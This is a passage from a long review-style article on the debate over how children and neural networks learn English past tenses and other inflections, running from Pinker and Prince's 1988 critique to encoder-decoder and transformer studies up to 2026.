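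The samples are small, some with fewer than 50 verbs, and children understand more verbs than they use in one sample. But even a rough count should reveal a jump as large as 20% to 80%. Nouns provide further evidence. Only four of the 25 most common English nouns for concrete, countable things have irregular plurals, so the nouns children know are never mostly irregular. Some children still show the same pattern. Adam said "feet" nine times, starting at the age of two, before first saying "foots" at nearly four.

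Pinker and Prince were less sure what does cause the change. They suggested that young children know "came" but have not yet worked out that it is the past tense of "come". Until children match stems with past forms, they have no pairs from which to learn a pattern. The 1986 network could not test this idea because its trainers always gave it matched pairs.

Pinker and Prince thought the network also gave the wrong explanation for a second fact, that children say "ated". In the network, such forms gain strength because two changes to "eat", one giving "ate" and the other "eated", blend together. Pinker and Prince thought that children instead mistake "ate" for a stem and correctly add -ed to it. A child who thinks "went" is a stem should also say "wenting" and "wents", and children do. They also say things like "Can you broke those". If children blended patterns, they should sometimes combine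 the wrong vowel change with -ed, but Pinker and Prince found at most one doubtful case, "brekked", in the transcripts of four children.

In the best test, from 1978, the psychologist Stan Kuczaj gave children a verb in a future form, such as "will eat", and asked them to turn it into the past. The task supplied the correct stem, so the children could not mistake "ate" for it. Errors like "ated" nearly vanished overall, and two of the three age groups made none. Blending does not easily explain this, because a blend also starts from the correct stem.

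The network deserves some credit for one odd prediction. It gave double endings to new verbs ending in p or k, such as "step", and Rumelhart and McClelland expected children to do so too. Pinker and Prince found "stoppeded", "ropeded", "likeded" and "pickeded" in the transcripts (though the first was hard to make out). They also found "makeded", "tieded" and "buyded", but the network's pattern would not predict the last two, whose stems end in vowels.

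Pinker and Prince's last charge is that two of the network's other successes do not favour it over rules. One is the order in which children master families of irregular verbs. They calculated how well the network's ranking of six families matched the preschoolers' ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The match was 0.77 for the first five passes after the training list grew, 0.31 for the next five and 0.14 for the next ten. They then ranked the families by how many irregular verbs shared each family's vowel changes, and this ranking matched the children's at 0.71. With only six families, the difference between 0.77 and 0.71 is meaningless. A learner that strengthened a candidate rule each time it met an example would do about as well as the network at its best.

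The network's other success was that it left verbs like "hit" and "cut" unchanged, as children often do. But these verbs all end in t or d, as regular past tenses do, so a child might think that "hit" already has its ending, or might learn a small rule for verbs of this kind. Evidence from English alone cannot easily distinguish these explanations. This criticism claims only that the network explains the behavior no better than rival accounts do, which would not matter much if the network had outperformed them elsewhere.

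### What they claimed about other networks

The charges do not establish what Pinker and Prince thought a better network could do. In their harshest statement, in the introduction, they wrote that the network's shortcomings were in many cases "due to central features of connectionist ideology and irremediable", or else repairable only by copying the symbolic theory. In the abstract, they likewise attributed many failures to the "connectionist architecture".

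Yet in the same introduction they criticised people who dismissed the network too quickly, including those who thought there was some reason in principle why such models could never extend to language as a whole. Near the end, they discussed networks with extra layers, trained by backpropagation. They saw no reason to predict with certainty that these would fail to master the past tense, and no reason to predict that they would succeed. They concluded that the problems they had found "do not demonstrate that interesting PDP models of language are impossible in principle". (PDP, short for parallel distributed processing, was Rumelhart and McClelland's name for their approach.)

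These statements are compatible. Pinker and Prince made a claim about pattern associators, not about what all neural networks can do in principle. They also claimed that children do not learn the regular past tense the way a pattern associator does. Their main point about more powerful networks was that nobody had yet built one that worked.

However, Pinker and Prince protected themselves against a network's future success. They wrote that a network with more layers might master the past tense only by implementing rules, in which case it would support the symbolic theory. They also wrote that a network would count against them if it departed from the rules in the same ways that people do, or if its middle layers made no sense in terms of rules. These conditions are vague, but they give some way for a successful network to be evidence against rules.

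### The exchange with Stevan Harnad

In September 1988, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked Pinker and Prince whether they thought the past tense was unlearnable, and whether it was unlearnable by networks in particular. Their argument survives in AIList Digest's *Harnad .vs. Pinker & Prince on language acquisition/connectionism* (1988), an issue of an email newsletter about AI.

Pinker and Prince thought that some networks might learn the past tense rule, and that a network deliberately wired to behave like a rule-learning program certainly could. They denied ever having said that pattern associators were unable in principle to learn the rule, "or anything else". They thought a pattern associator was "the wrong tool for the job" because it finds correlations between features of the input and features of the output, whereas the regular ending is added to a verb regardless of how the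 verb sounds.

The words "or anything else" make Pinker and Prince's denial too broad. They had written that the 1986 network could not learn to copy a stem, and their Oykangand and "wring" examples both prove that certain networks cannot do certain things. The denial is accurate for the regular past tense and for networks in general.

Pinker and Prince also predicted that other networks linking sound features to sound features would fail on regular verbs in the same way, though they stressed that they did not mean every conceivable network. They reported that Dania Egedi and Richard Sproat of AT&T Bell Laboratories had already confirmed this. Egedi and Sproat's network had three layers of units, while the 1986 network had two, and it learned by backpropagation. It recorded the position of each sound instead of using three-sound pieces and had a completely different decoder. According to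 Pinker and Prince, its successes and failures were nonetheless "virtually identical" to those of the earlier network.

If that description is right, it is Pinker and Prince's best evidence that the trouble went beyond one bad encoding, because Egedi and Sproat had changed nearly everything that a defender of the 1986 network might blame. In their paper, Pinker and Prince had predicted trouble for two-layer pattern associators, and had written that networks with more layers escaped the limits that set the 1986 network apart from symbolic theories. In the exchange, however, they counted a three-layer network's failure as confirmation. This extended their claim to networks of any depth that learned the regular past tense by associating sound features. The broader claim is bolder and easier to refute, because a deeper network that succeeded would count against it.

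Harnad accepted the denial but still found the paper ambiguous, and quoted passages that seemed to conflict. He unfairly quoted Pinker and Prince as suggesting that the problems might come from the limits of two-layer networks, when they were stating an opponent's reply before answering it. He also quoted their remark that many aspects of the internal representations in rule-based accounts "cannot be learned in any obvious way". They were discussing the training procedure of 1986, but readers could easily take the remark as a claim about all networks.

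Harnad had a better argument about the evidence. He had claimed at the start that a statistical learner should be able to learn the whole pattern, including the regular ending as the default. Pinker and Prince replied that this was false of both the 1986 network and Egedi and Sproat's. They challenged Harnad to demonstrate it, and warned against treating networks as "a kind of miraculous wonder tissue that can do anything". Harnad answered that two networks had failed to learn the past tense, "but how many tries is that?" He argued that a learner could sample many verbs, discover that one ending usually works, and treat the rest as exceptions with patterns of their own. He suggested that the sound features might have left out something necessary, or that a network might need to learn plurals as well.

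Two failures are very little evidence about what networks can learn, but Harnad had no working network to offer. He said someone could settle the matter by building a network that learned the pattern, or by proving that no network of a given kind could learn it from the data that children get. Another failure would only be evidence against the network that failed.

Pinker and Prince had argued that a network implements a rule if its designers consult the rule when deciding how to wire it. Harnad asked what follows if the network instead acquires the rule through training. He saw this as the main difference between the two approaches, a choice between getting rules by "theft or honest toil". Pinker and Prince's second reply in the exchange was a few lines long and left his question unanswered.

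### How the critique became a verdict on all networks

Many people drew a simpler conclusion from the critique, that the 1986 network's flaws were intrinsic to neural networks and that trying to build better models was pointless. Seidenberg and Plaut write that critics treated the network as if it were the best that neural networks could do. Kirov and Cotterell, who set out in 2018 to rebut the critique with a modern network, write that many linguists and cognitive scientists still did not consider neural networks a viable way to model language. They also write that Pinker and Prince suggested their theoretical objections would apply to any neural network.

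Pinker and Prince had explicitly denied claiming that no network could work, but their wording was easy to misread. Even careful readers shortened it. Seidenberg and Plaut describe the issue as whether the network's limitations were "irremediable" because they came from a connectionist ideology that Seidenberg and Plaut themselves call "bankrupt". Pinker and Prince's sentence applied to "many cases" and allowed for repairs that borrowed from symbolic theory. Without those two qualifications, a complaint about a particular design becomes a claim that no design could work.

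The qualifications were also easy to miss. Pinker and Prince put their clearest denial in an email newsletter. A milder version appears in the last paragraph of their paper, after more than a hundred pages on the model's failures. In the abstract, they attribute those failures to the connectionist architecture and do not mention that other networks might do better.

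## Repaired networks and the two-mechanism theory, 1991 to 2003

Several modellers treated the 1988 critique as a list of faults to fix. By 1991 they had dropped the three-sound pieces and added a hidden layer of units between the input and the output. Meanwhile, Pinker and his colleagues developed a rival theory, in which a rule produces regular past tenses and memory supplies irregular ones.

### A network with a constant vocabulary

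The 1986 network began to produce "comed" just when its trainers added many regular verbs to its training. The psychologists Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman therefore kept the vocabulary the same throughout training. Plunkett describes their network in *Connectionists Approaches to Language Processing and Acquisition* (1991). It had 20 input, 20 hidden and 20 output units, and it learned 500 invented verbs, each three sounds long. Some verbs took an ending, some stayed the same (like "hit"), some changed their vowel (like "sing") and a few had unrelated past forms (like "go").

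The repaired network still overregularised. It got some irregular verbs right, then treated them as regular, then recovered, although the training list had not changed. Competition among the four kinds of verb was enough to cause the errors, which answered the criticism that the errors depended on a sudden influx of regular verbs.

The simulations also suggested why the oddest verbs in a language tend to be common ones. The network mastered verbs like "go" only if there were few of them and each appeared more than 20 times per training pass. Sound patterns helped with the other irregular verbs. When Plunkett and Marchman assigned verbs to the four kinds at random, the network never mastered all four in the same run. When they made every unchanging verb end in a sound like t or d, as in English, the network learned all the unchanging verbs in several runs.

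However, the 1991 network was trained on a very artificial language. It could process verbs of only one length, and two of its output units stood for ready-made endings, so it had to choose an ending but not produce its sounds. Even with these simplifications, Jackson, Constandse and Cottrell note, the network did not completely master the task. In a second series of simulations, reported in *From rote learning to system building* (1993), Plunkett and Marchman let the vocabulary grow gradually. They argued that this growth could move a single network from memorising verbs to treating them systematically, which is when it starts to make errors on irregular verbs.

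### Real verbs and connections that copy

MacWhinney and Leinbach (1991), in *Implementations are not conceptualizations*, returned to English. They gave each sound a place in a template of 18 slots, alternating three slots for consonants with two for vowels. "Algal" and "algalgal", which the 1986 network could not distinguish, would fill different slots. In additional simulations, the network also handled words that sound alike and produced forms like "ated" from "ate". They acknowledged one failure, that the network did not reproduce the early period in which children get irregular verbs right.

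*Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs* (1994), by the computer scientist Charles Ling, criticizes the template for excluding many longer verbs, especially those from Latin and French. The template also put the regular ending in different slots for verbs of different lengths, so the network had to learn the same ending several times. MacWhinney and Leinbach had trained the network on 1,650 verbs but tested it on only 13 new ones, all irregular, and it got nine wrong. They had not tested any new regular verbs, so nobody could tell whether the repaired network had learned the regular pattern.

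The network also had connections that copied the input directly to the output, which gave it half of the rule "copy the stem and add -ed" before training began. Pinker and Prince had used almost the same wiring as their example of a network that carries out a rule.

Ling ran the missing test himself, training networks of a similar design on regular verbs and testing them on the regular verbs he had left out. For comparison, he built a symbolic learner that learns a series of questions about the stem's sounds and uses the answers to choose each sound of the past tense. If it has no example of a sound, it can copy that sound into the past tense.

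| Regular verbs in training | Network | Network with copy connections | Symbolic learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.3% | 14.6% | 55.4% |
| 100 | 24.9% | 34.6% | 72.9% |
| 300 | 58.2% | 59.8% | 87.0% |
| 500 | 67.9% | 82.6% | 92.5% |
| 1,000 | 87.3% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Each row comes from a single random sample, but the trend is clear. Most of the networks' errors were failures to preserve the stem, with sounds dropped or changed. Pinker and Prince had described this weakness, and it remained even with a hidden layer. But it shrank as the number of verbs grew, which suggests that some of the 1986 network's trouble with new verbs came from its small vocabulary. Pinker and Prince had predicted that deeper networks would fail on regular verbs in the same way, and Ling's results support this prediction at 300 verbs but much less at 1,000.

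### A rule for regular verbs and a memory for the rest

In *Words and Rules*, Pinker connects the past tense to a general division in language between memorised words and rules for combining them. A speaker who wants the past tense of "come" searches memory and finds "came", which blocks the rule that adds -ed. The rule applies when the search finds nothing. Because the memory is associative, similar words strengthen one another, so people sometimes say "splung" for the invented verb "spling". Pinker therefore keeps something like the 1986 network for irregular verbs but denies that such a network produces the regular ones.

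McClelland and Patterson set out where this theory and a single network disagree:

| Question | Rule plus memory | Single network |
|---|---|---|
| How do children acquire the regular ending? | Suddenly | Gradually |
| Do a verb's sound and meaning affect whether it gets the regular ending? | Not once memory has failed to supply a form | Yes |
| Can damage remove the regular ending alone? | Yes | No, because both kinds of verb share one mechanism |

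Some evidence that seemed to favour the rule turned out to fit both theories. A verb's frequency strongly affects how people produce irregular past tenses but has little or no effect on regular ones. Pinker took this as evidence that people look up irregular forms and compute regular ones. But Kim Daugherty and Mark Seidenberg reported in *Rules or Connections?* (1992) that a network with no rule showed the same effects.

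### How often children say "comed"

Gary Marcus, Pinker and colleagues collected 11,521 irregular past tenses from the speech of 83 children for *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992). The median child overregularised only 2.5% of them. An earlier version, Marcus, Ullman and colleagues' *Overregularization* (1990), gives the rate for each child as

$$\frac{\text{overregularised forms}}{\text{overregularised forms}+\text{correct irregular forms}}$$

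Adam's overregularisation rate was 2%, Sarah's 3% and Eve's 7%. A boy called Abe was far above the rest at 23%, but even he overregularised only about half the time in his worst month. The 1986 network fits these figures badly because, for about twenty training passes, its regularised forms were stronger than the correct ones.

Marcus and colleagues explained the errors as lapses of memory. A child who fails to retrieve "came" has nothing to block the rule, and says "comed". As this predicts, children made fewer errors on the irregular forms that their parents used most. A network would also make fewer errors on these forms, because it learns frequent verbs better. Two other findings are harder to explain with a network. Children made fewer errors on irregular verbs that sounded like other irregular verbs, but no more errors on those that sounded like regular verbs. Errors also did not increase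 when children or their parents used more regular verbs. The second finding counts against both Rumelhart and McClelland's explanation and Plunkett and Marchman's idea that a growing vocabulary drives the change.

The 2.5% figure is a poor guide to particular verbs, however, because a child's correct uses of common verbs can keep the overall rate low even when the child usually gets another verb wrong. Abe said "said" correctly 277 times and got it wrong three times, but he said "came" 19 times and "comed" or "camed" 54 times. The psychologist Michael Maratsos argued in *More overregularizations after all* (2000) that most children's overall rates would be low even if they treated "comed" as a genuine alternative to "came". He found substantial periods of overregularisation in Abe, Adam and Sarah. Marcus and colleagues had looked for such periods and pointed out that Adam never exceeded 10%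 on any verb he used at least ten times, so the errors really were rare for some children.

McClelland and Patterson's reply concerned how quickly children learn the regular ending. Pinker had described the child's discovery of the rule as a "Eureka" moment, and Marcus and colleagues reported that Adam's first error fell within a three-month period in which his use of the ending rose from 0% to 100%. The 100% came from only eight observations. James Hoeffner, who reanalysed the transcripts for his doctoral thesis, noted that one could equally choose a six-month period in which the rate rose from 24% to 44%. All three children he studied took about a year to use the ending fairly reliably. This is good evidence against sudden mastery but weaker evidence against a rule, because a child could discover a rule in a moment and still forget to use it for months.

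### A German ending that few nouns take

It is hard to tell from English whether people treat -ed as a default because it is a rule or because most verbs take it. German plurals separate the two explanations. Pinker and the neuroscientist Michael Ullman put the share of German nouns that take -s at about 7%, yet speakers extend it to names and unusual new words. A learner that favoured the most common ending would choose a different one. In 1995, Marcus and another group of colleagues listed 21 circumstances in which memory should fail to supply a plural, and argued that German speakers use -s in all of them.

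McClelland and Patterson replied that speakers do not use -s uniformly. Ulrike Hahn and Ramin Nakisa had tested several of the 21 circumstances in 2000 and found that speakers used -s at a high, nearly uniform rate only for surnames. Two members of the Mann family are "Manns", but two girls named Ulrike can be "Ulriken". Sound also matters, since borrowed words are especially likely to take -s if they end in a full vowel.

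Hahn and Nakisa's results make it hard to call -s a default that applies wherever memory fails, but they do not explain why such a rare ending spreads to new words. Some modellers suggested that a network can learn a rare default if the words that take it vary widely in sound, while the other words fall into groups that sound alike. Pinker and Ullman replied that in Hebrew, regular and irregular nouns sound alike, but speakers still extend the regular plurals to unusual words.

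### Patients who lose one kind of verb

If a rule and a memory are separate, brain damage should sometimes harm one more than the other. Ullman and colleagues described a patient with halting, ungrammatical speech who correctly produced the past tense of 69% of irregular verbs but only 20% of regular verbs and 5% of invented verbs. Pinker and Ullman contrasted this patient with one who spoke fluently but had trouble finding words, and who got 90% of regular verbs and 63% of irregular verbs right.

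McClelland and Patterson suspected that the first patient's trouble was with pronunciation. The regular past tenses in the test ended in 2.0 consonants on average, and the irregular ones in 1.2. "Flaked" is harder to say than "took", whether or not forming it takes a rule. Seidenberg and Plaut add that patients with this kind of speech problem also struggle with words like "strict", which has a similar ending but no -ed. They attribute the opposite pattern, greater trouble with irregular verbs, to damaged knowledge of meaning, which those verbs depend on more heavily.

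To test such an account, Marc Joanisse and Seidenberg built a network in 1999 that combined sound and meaning. It could give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses, which no network that received only sounds could do. Damaging its two parts affected regular and irregular verbs differently. But Pinker and Ullman objected that the meaning part had one unit for each word and did not represent meanings, so it was a mental dictionary, as their own theory required. They added that damage to the sound part harmed invented verbs without making regular verbs harder than irregular ones. They also cited a patient who understood words and had trouble only retrieving their forms, yet did worse on irregular verbs. The patients therefore show that damage can impair one kind of verb more than the other, but not that one of the damaged parts contains a rule.

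### The 2002 exchange

The two sides summed up their cases in the same issue of *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in November 2002, but they did not always argue about the same theory. McClelland and Patterson attacked the idea that children acquire a rule suddenly and then apply it uniformly. Pinker and Ullman defended a looser theory, in which people may also memorise regular forms, especially those of verbs that resemble irregular ones, such as "blinked". An effect of frequency or sound on "blinked" would then not count against the theory. Allowing for memorised regulars is reasonable, since people can memorise almost anything, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

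The two sides also disagreed about whether meaning affects how people form the past tense. In 2002, Michael Ramscar put the invented verb "frink" into stories. People tended to choose "frank" as the past tense when the story suggested drinking, but more of them chose "frinked" when it suggested blinking. McClelland and Patterson took this as evidence that meaning influences the regular ending. Pinker and Ullman replied that a change of meaning alone hardly ever makes an irregular verb regular. For example, people say that someone who lost money "took a bath", not "taked a bath".

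Pinker and Ullman also accused the modellers of building rules into networks that were supposed to work without them. Many later networks had one output unit for each kind of past tense, so they only picked a pattern from a list. Another mechanism would have to copy the stem and apply the pattern, and Pinker and Ullman called that mechanism a rule. This is a fair description of some of the repairs, including the copy connections. They also predicted that the need for structured representations and operations for combining them would become even clearer once modellers tackled sentences and languages with richer word structure. They gave no date, and they allowed that a network might contain such operations, so a network's success would refute the prediction only if someone also looked inside the network and found none.

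### Albright and Hayes's islands of reliability

In 2003, Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes published the most awkward result for a uniform rule. Sandeep Prasada and Pinker had earlier asked people to rate past tenses of invented verbs such as "plip", which resembles many English words, and "ploamph", which resembles none. People rated the regular past tenses of the familiar-sounding verbs higher. Prasada and Pinker thought this was because words like "ploamph" are odd in themselves, so they subtracted people's ratings of the stems and concluded that similarity to regular verbs had no effect. McClelland and Patterson warn that the subtraction may have removed a real effect.

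Albright and Hayes avoided the problem by using only natural-sounding stems. They also wrote a program that searched English verbs for "islands of reliability", groups of similar-sounding verbs that nearly all form the past tense the same way. For example, their list contained more than 300 verbs that end in a voiceless hissing or breathy sound, like "rush" and "laugh", all regular. People rated a regular past tense higher if the invented verb belonged to such an island. The effect remained after Albright and Hayes allowed for competition from irregular patterns.

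This contradicts the prediction that the regular ending ignores a stem's resemblance to other verbs. It doesn't rule out mental rules, because the program that found the islands learned rules too, though it learned many narrow ones, some more dependable than others, instead of one that covers every verb. Seidenberg and Plaut point out that Pinker's theory could absorb the result by letting associative memory influence all verbs, but they think this would turn it back into the 1986 proposal and make the rule unnecessary. That goes a little too far, since a rule might still be needed for verbs like "ploamph", which don't resemble any familiar verbs.

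### Why Seidenberg and Plaut could not name a winner

In 2014, Seidenberg and Plaut looked back at the experiments and found that most results fell between the two predictions. Whatever the experimenters varied usually affected both regular and irregular forms, but not equally. For example, when people rated past tenses of the baseball verb "fly out" from 1 to 7, "flied out to left field" scored 4.25 and "flew out to left field" scored 3.94. Pinker's theory predicts the direction of the difference, but it also predicts that "flew out" should sound plainly wrong. By comparison, "flied off the handle" scored 1.81.

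Each side could explain such results without giving up its theory. Pinker's side could say that the rule works as described but that memory, meaning or the experiment sometimes interferes. The modellers could say that a network's mistakes come from details of its construction, not from the idea behind it. Seidenberg and Plaut write, "We all take credit for successes and outsource the failures". They think the modellers have the better excuse, because anyone can change a working network and find out what caused the mistake. Pinker's theory did not exist as a working model, so nobody could check whether its parts would fit together.

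But the modellers never produced one network that explained all the main findings. Seidenberg and Plaut compare the work to Whack-A-Mole, because every time a model solved one problem, another appeared. Their admission is more credible because Seidenberg had built several of the networks and both men clearly prefer the network approach.

Seidenberg and Plaut also doubt that the past tense could have settled the larger argument. Pinker had compared it to the fruit fly, which biologists study because it shares so much with other animals. Seidenberg and Plaut reply that the English past tense is unusually simple even among systems of word endings, and that it lacks the complicated structure of sentences that first led linguists to propose abstract rules.

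## The past tense tested again, 2018 to 2026

When Seidenberg and Plaut reviewed the debate in 2014, nobody had built a network that could do the whole past tense task. The one that later came closest was an encoder-decoder network, a design engineers had developed to translate sentences between languages. In 2018, Kirov and Cotterell trained one on Rumelhart and McClelland's original task of producing the past tense of English verbs from their stems.

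The network produced the right form for nearly every regular verb, including verbs that were not in its training data. This does not show whether it generalises as people do, which most later studies have examined.

### A translation network learns verbs

An encoder-decoder consists of two networks. The encoder reads the stem one sound at a time and stores a record of each sound and its context. The decoder then produces the past tense one sound at a time until it produces an end-of-word marker. At each step, it also uses a technique called attention to draw on the encoder's records, giving some more weight than others. When the decoder produces the k in "walked", for example, most of the weight can fall on the record for the k in "walk".

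At each step, the decoder assigns a probability to every possible next sound. The probability of a whole past tense $y$, given the stem $x$, is the product of these probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{n} p(y_n\mid y_1,\dots,y_{n-1},x)$$

Here $y_n$ is the $n$th sound, and the last item is the end marker. If each of the four sounds in "walked" and the end marker gets a probability of 0.99, the whole word gets $0.99^5$, or about 0.95.

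The network can therefore score a string of sounds of any length. It needs no three-sound pieces, no template with a fixed number of slots and no list of candidates. Kirov and Cotterell also left out the features, such as voicing, that Rumelhart and McClelland had built in. They represented each sound as a list of 300 numbers, which training adjusted.

They randomly split 4,039 English verbs, 168 of them irregular, into 80% for training the network, 10% for checks during development and 10% for the final test. Each verb counted once, however common it was, because there is evidence that people generalise from how many different words follow a pattern and not from how often they hear each word. For comparison, they ran Albright and Hayes's 2003 rule learner.

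| Verbs | Encoder-decoder | Rule learner |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, in training | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Regular, new | 98.9% | 100% |
| Irregular, in training | 97.6% | 0% |
| Irregular, new | 28.6% | 0% |

The 1986 network had got between 67% and 76% of new regular verbs right, depending on how one counts. Kirov and Cotterell's network never produced a blend like "ated", and the few mistakes they list include "thun" for "thinned" and "drooled" for "drawled".

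The network's 28.6% is low, but a person would do much the same. Somebody who had never heard "threw" could not work it out from "throw", because the past tense of "grow" is "grew" but that of "show" is "showed". The sensible guess is "throwed", and all the network's mistakes on new irregular verbs were of this kind. The verbs it got right contained a clue. "Retold", "partook" and "withdrew" are familiar verbs with a prefix, "slung" follows "clung", and "forsook" resembles "took". A score near 100% would suggest that the answers had leaked into the training data. The exact percentage means little, because it is based on only about 17 verbs, a tenth of the 168.

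This result went against Pinker and Prince's prediction that other networks linking sounds to sounds would also fail on regular verbs. It also met their challenge to Harnad, thirty years later, because the network had learned the regular ending as a default for ordinary English verbs. Some of the improvement probably came from more data, since the new network trained on about 3,100 regular verbs and the old one on 336. But Pinker and Prince had blamed the old network's design, not the size of its vocabulary.

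They had also said that a successful network might turn out to be implementing rules. Kirov and Cotterell could not rule that out, because they did not know what their network was doing internally, or even whether it handled regular and irregular verbs separately. They deliberately avoided the question of whether it used rules.

### What became of the eight charges

Kirov and Cotterell wrote that their network disposed of many of the 1988 criticisms, though not all.

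| Charge from 1988 | Position after the 2018 experiment |
|---|---|
| 1. Cannot represent certain words | Fell. The encoder reads sounds in order, so "algal" and "algalgal" get different codes |
| 2. Cannot learn many rules, such as doubling a word | Not tested |
| 3. Can learn rules that no language has | Open. The new network could probably learn to say words backwards too |
| 4. Cannot explain sound patterns shared by several endings | Mostly fell. One network learned four verb forms together |
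| 5. Cannot explain why regular and irregular verbs differ, as in "flied out" | Open. The network still receives only sounds |
| 6. Fails to master the English past tense | Fell |
| 7. Explains "comed" and "ated" wrongly | Partly answered. No "ated", but no overall dip in accuracy either |
| 8. Explains two other facts about children no better than rules would | Not tested |

The fourth charge depended on each ending having its own network. Kirov and Cotterell labeled each stem with the form they wanted, so that one network could produce "walked", "walking", "walks" and the past participle. This network ended up about as accurate as one trained on a single ending, but it needed fewer passes through the training data, as one would expect if learning one ending helped it learn another.

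A simple form of the fifth charge still holds. The network cannot tell "write" from "right", just as the 1986 network could not tell "ring" from "wring". Kirov and Cotterell call this trivial, because a designer could add a label to distinguish the two verbs, and because the rule learner that Pinker and Prince proposed could not distinguish them either. Their reply addresses "write" and "right", but not "flied out".

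Kirov and Cotterell warned against treating their network as a stand-in for a child. Their training list never changed, and the network's accuracy on irregular verbs as a group showed no clear dip. For some irregular verbs, though, its answers alternated between wrong and right, a pattern Plunkett and Marchman had predicted. The network gave "clinged" after five passes, "clung" after 11, "clinged" again after 14 and "clung" after 18, before it settled.

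### The same network, trained fifty times

Their boldest claim was about how adults inflect invented verbs. Albright and Hayes had asked people for the past tenses of verbs such as "rife" and counted how many said "rifed" and how many said "rofe". Kirov and Cotterell compared those counts with their network's probabilities using a rank correlation, which is 1 if people and network put the verbs in the same order and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The network scored 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, while the rule learner scored 0.35 and 0.36.

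Those figures came from a single trained network. A network's weights start at random values, so each training run gives a slightly different network. In *Are we there yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) trained the same design 20 times. Every run learned the real verbs almost perfectly, which confirmed Kirov and Cotterell's main result. But the correlation with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. The 2018 figures were near the top of what the design could achieve.

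The instability arose because the network usually put nearly all its probability on one answer. For "nold", one run gave "nolded" 98.7% and "nelt" 1.2%, with "neelded" next. The runs mostly agreed on the first choice, but rarely on the second. People disagree with one another much more than the runs did.

A fairer comparison might treat each trained network as one speaker. Corkery and colleagues trained 50 networks and drew 100 answers per verb from each. Like people, the networks as a group gave more irregular forms to verbs that resembled real irregular ones. The fit for individual verbs was still poor, at 0.45 for regular forms and 0.19 for irregular ones. The networks also produced irregular forms too often. People gave only one verb, "chind", an irregular past tense more often than a regular one. They left it as "chind", while the networks produced "chound" most often.

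Corkery and colleagues compared the models on eight measures. On six of them, the rule learner from 2003 best predicted what people do with invented verbs, even though it could not produce any real irregular verbs.

Shorter training improved the fit. After ten passes, the average correlations were 0.47 and 0.50, but the networks had learned only 6.5% of the real irregular verbs, too few for a model of an adult. Newer designs have not clearly solved the problem. In *How do we get there?*, Ma and Gao (2022) gave the English test to transformers, the kind of network used in large language models. A later review of this research reports that these also matched people only weakly.

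Corkery and colleagues did find some evidence in the network's favour. Its internal states sorted the sounds into three groups, according to whether the past tense adds a t sound, a d sound or an extra syllable. Rumelhart and McClelland had supplied their model with the features that make this distinction, whereas this network learned it from examples.

But all the invented verbs sounded like normal English, and Corkery and colleagues suggested that a stricter test would use less familiar words, like "out-Gorbachev".

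### German plurals and unfamiliar nouns

German offers a test of that kind. In 1995, Marcus and his colleagues predicted that networks would extend the most common plural to unfamiliar nouns, while speakers would default to the rare ending -s. McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez tested this in *Inflecting when there's no majority* (2020), using the 24 invented nouns from the 1995 study. Half of them, such as "Bral", rhyme with real German nouns, and the other half, such as "Bnöhk", sound odd. They asked 150 German speakers for the plurals, then trained the encoder-decoder 25 times on real nouns and gave it the same list.

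| Ending | Speakers, rhyming nouns | Speakers, odd nouns | Networks, rhyming nouns | Networks, odd nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -e | 45% | 45% | 68% | 92% |
| -en | 25% | 35% | 6% | 3% |
| -er | 17% | 7% | 22% | 3% |
| -s | 4% | 6% | 4% | 2% |

As predicted, the networks relied even more heavily on -e for odd nouns. The prediction about people was less accurate. Speakers used -s slightly more for odd nouns than for rhyming ones, but still only 6% of the time, and their use of -en rose much more. Neither ending looks like a general default.

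The networks' preference for -e was reasonable. Although -en is more common in German overall, McCurdy and colleagues presented every invented noun as neuter, and short neuter nouns usually take -e. The networks had learned this pattern, and they gave the correct plural for 88.8% of real nouns that were not in their training data. But they failed to reproduce the variety in people's answers and the way those answers shifted when a word sounded strange. Some of the variety may come from regional dialects, which the training data left out. That would help explain why the networks' answers were too uniform, but not why they used -e more often for strange-sounding nouns while people used -en more often.

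### A Spanish pattern that people mostly ignore

About 7% of Spanish verbs follow a pattern that seems to have no basis in sound or meaning. *Salir*, "to leave", has the stem *sal-* in *sales* ("you leave") but *salg-* in *salgo* ("I leave"). The stem *salg-* also appears throughout the present subjunctive, in forms such as *salgas*, which Spanish uses after expressions of wishing or necessity. Linguists disagree about whether speakers know this as a general pattern or just memorise the verbs.

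In 2015, Andrew Nevins and colleagues tested 107 Spanish speakers on 15 invented verbs of this type. In one item, the "you" form was *llutes* and the "I" form was *lluso*, and speakers had to give the "you" form of the subjunctive. They would say *llusas* if they extended the irregular pattern, or *llutas* if they kept the stem of the other "you" form. Speakers used the irregular stem in only 33% of their answers.

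In *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn*, Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2025) gave the same items to small transformers trained only on Spanish verbs. They varied the share of irregular verbs in training.

| | Answers with the irregular stem |
|---|---|
| People | 33% |
| Networks, 10% irregular verbs in training | 49% |
| Networks, 50% irregular verbs | 44% |
| Networks, 90% irregular verbs | 43% |

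The networks did better than people if the irregular pattern is counted as correct, but this makes them worse models of people. People favoured the regular alternative for all 15 verbs. The networks trained on a realistic mix were split almost evenly, and their ranking of the verbs had no reliable relation to the human ranking.

A second study, *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2026), compared five transformers that differed in how they handled grammatical labels such as "subjunctive" and "singular". Three ignored the order of the labels. With a realistic share of irregular verbs in training, these three got 55% to 58% of the forms of new irregular verbs right, while the other two got 37% and 10%.

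On the invented verbs, the three better designs used the irregular stem in 79% to 88% of subjunctive forms and almost never in the "I" form. They had apparently learned a simpler rule than the real pattern, that the subjunctive takes a different stem. People used the irregular stem more often in the "I" form (37%) than in the subjunctive (27% to 29%). The other two designs showed no preference. So the design that learned real Spanish best did not match people more closely on invented verbs.

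The human figures also need some caution. Nevins and colleagues used consonant changes that do not occur in Spanish, such as t to s, to stop participants from copying real verbs. Critics think this also stopped participants from using a pattern they knew. In an Italian study that let people choose between two forms, about 60% picked the irregular one. The Spanish speakers also read whole sentences, while the networks received only verb forms and labels.

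### Language models take the wug test

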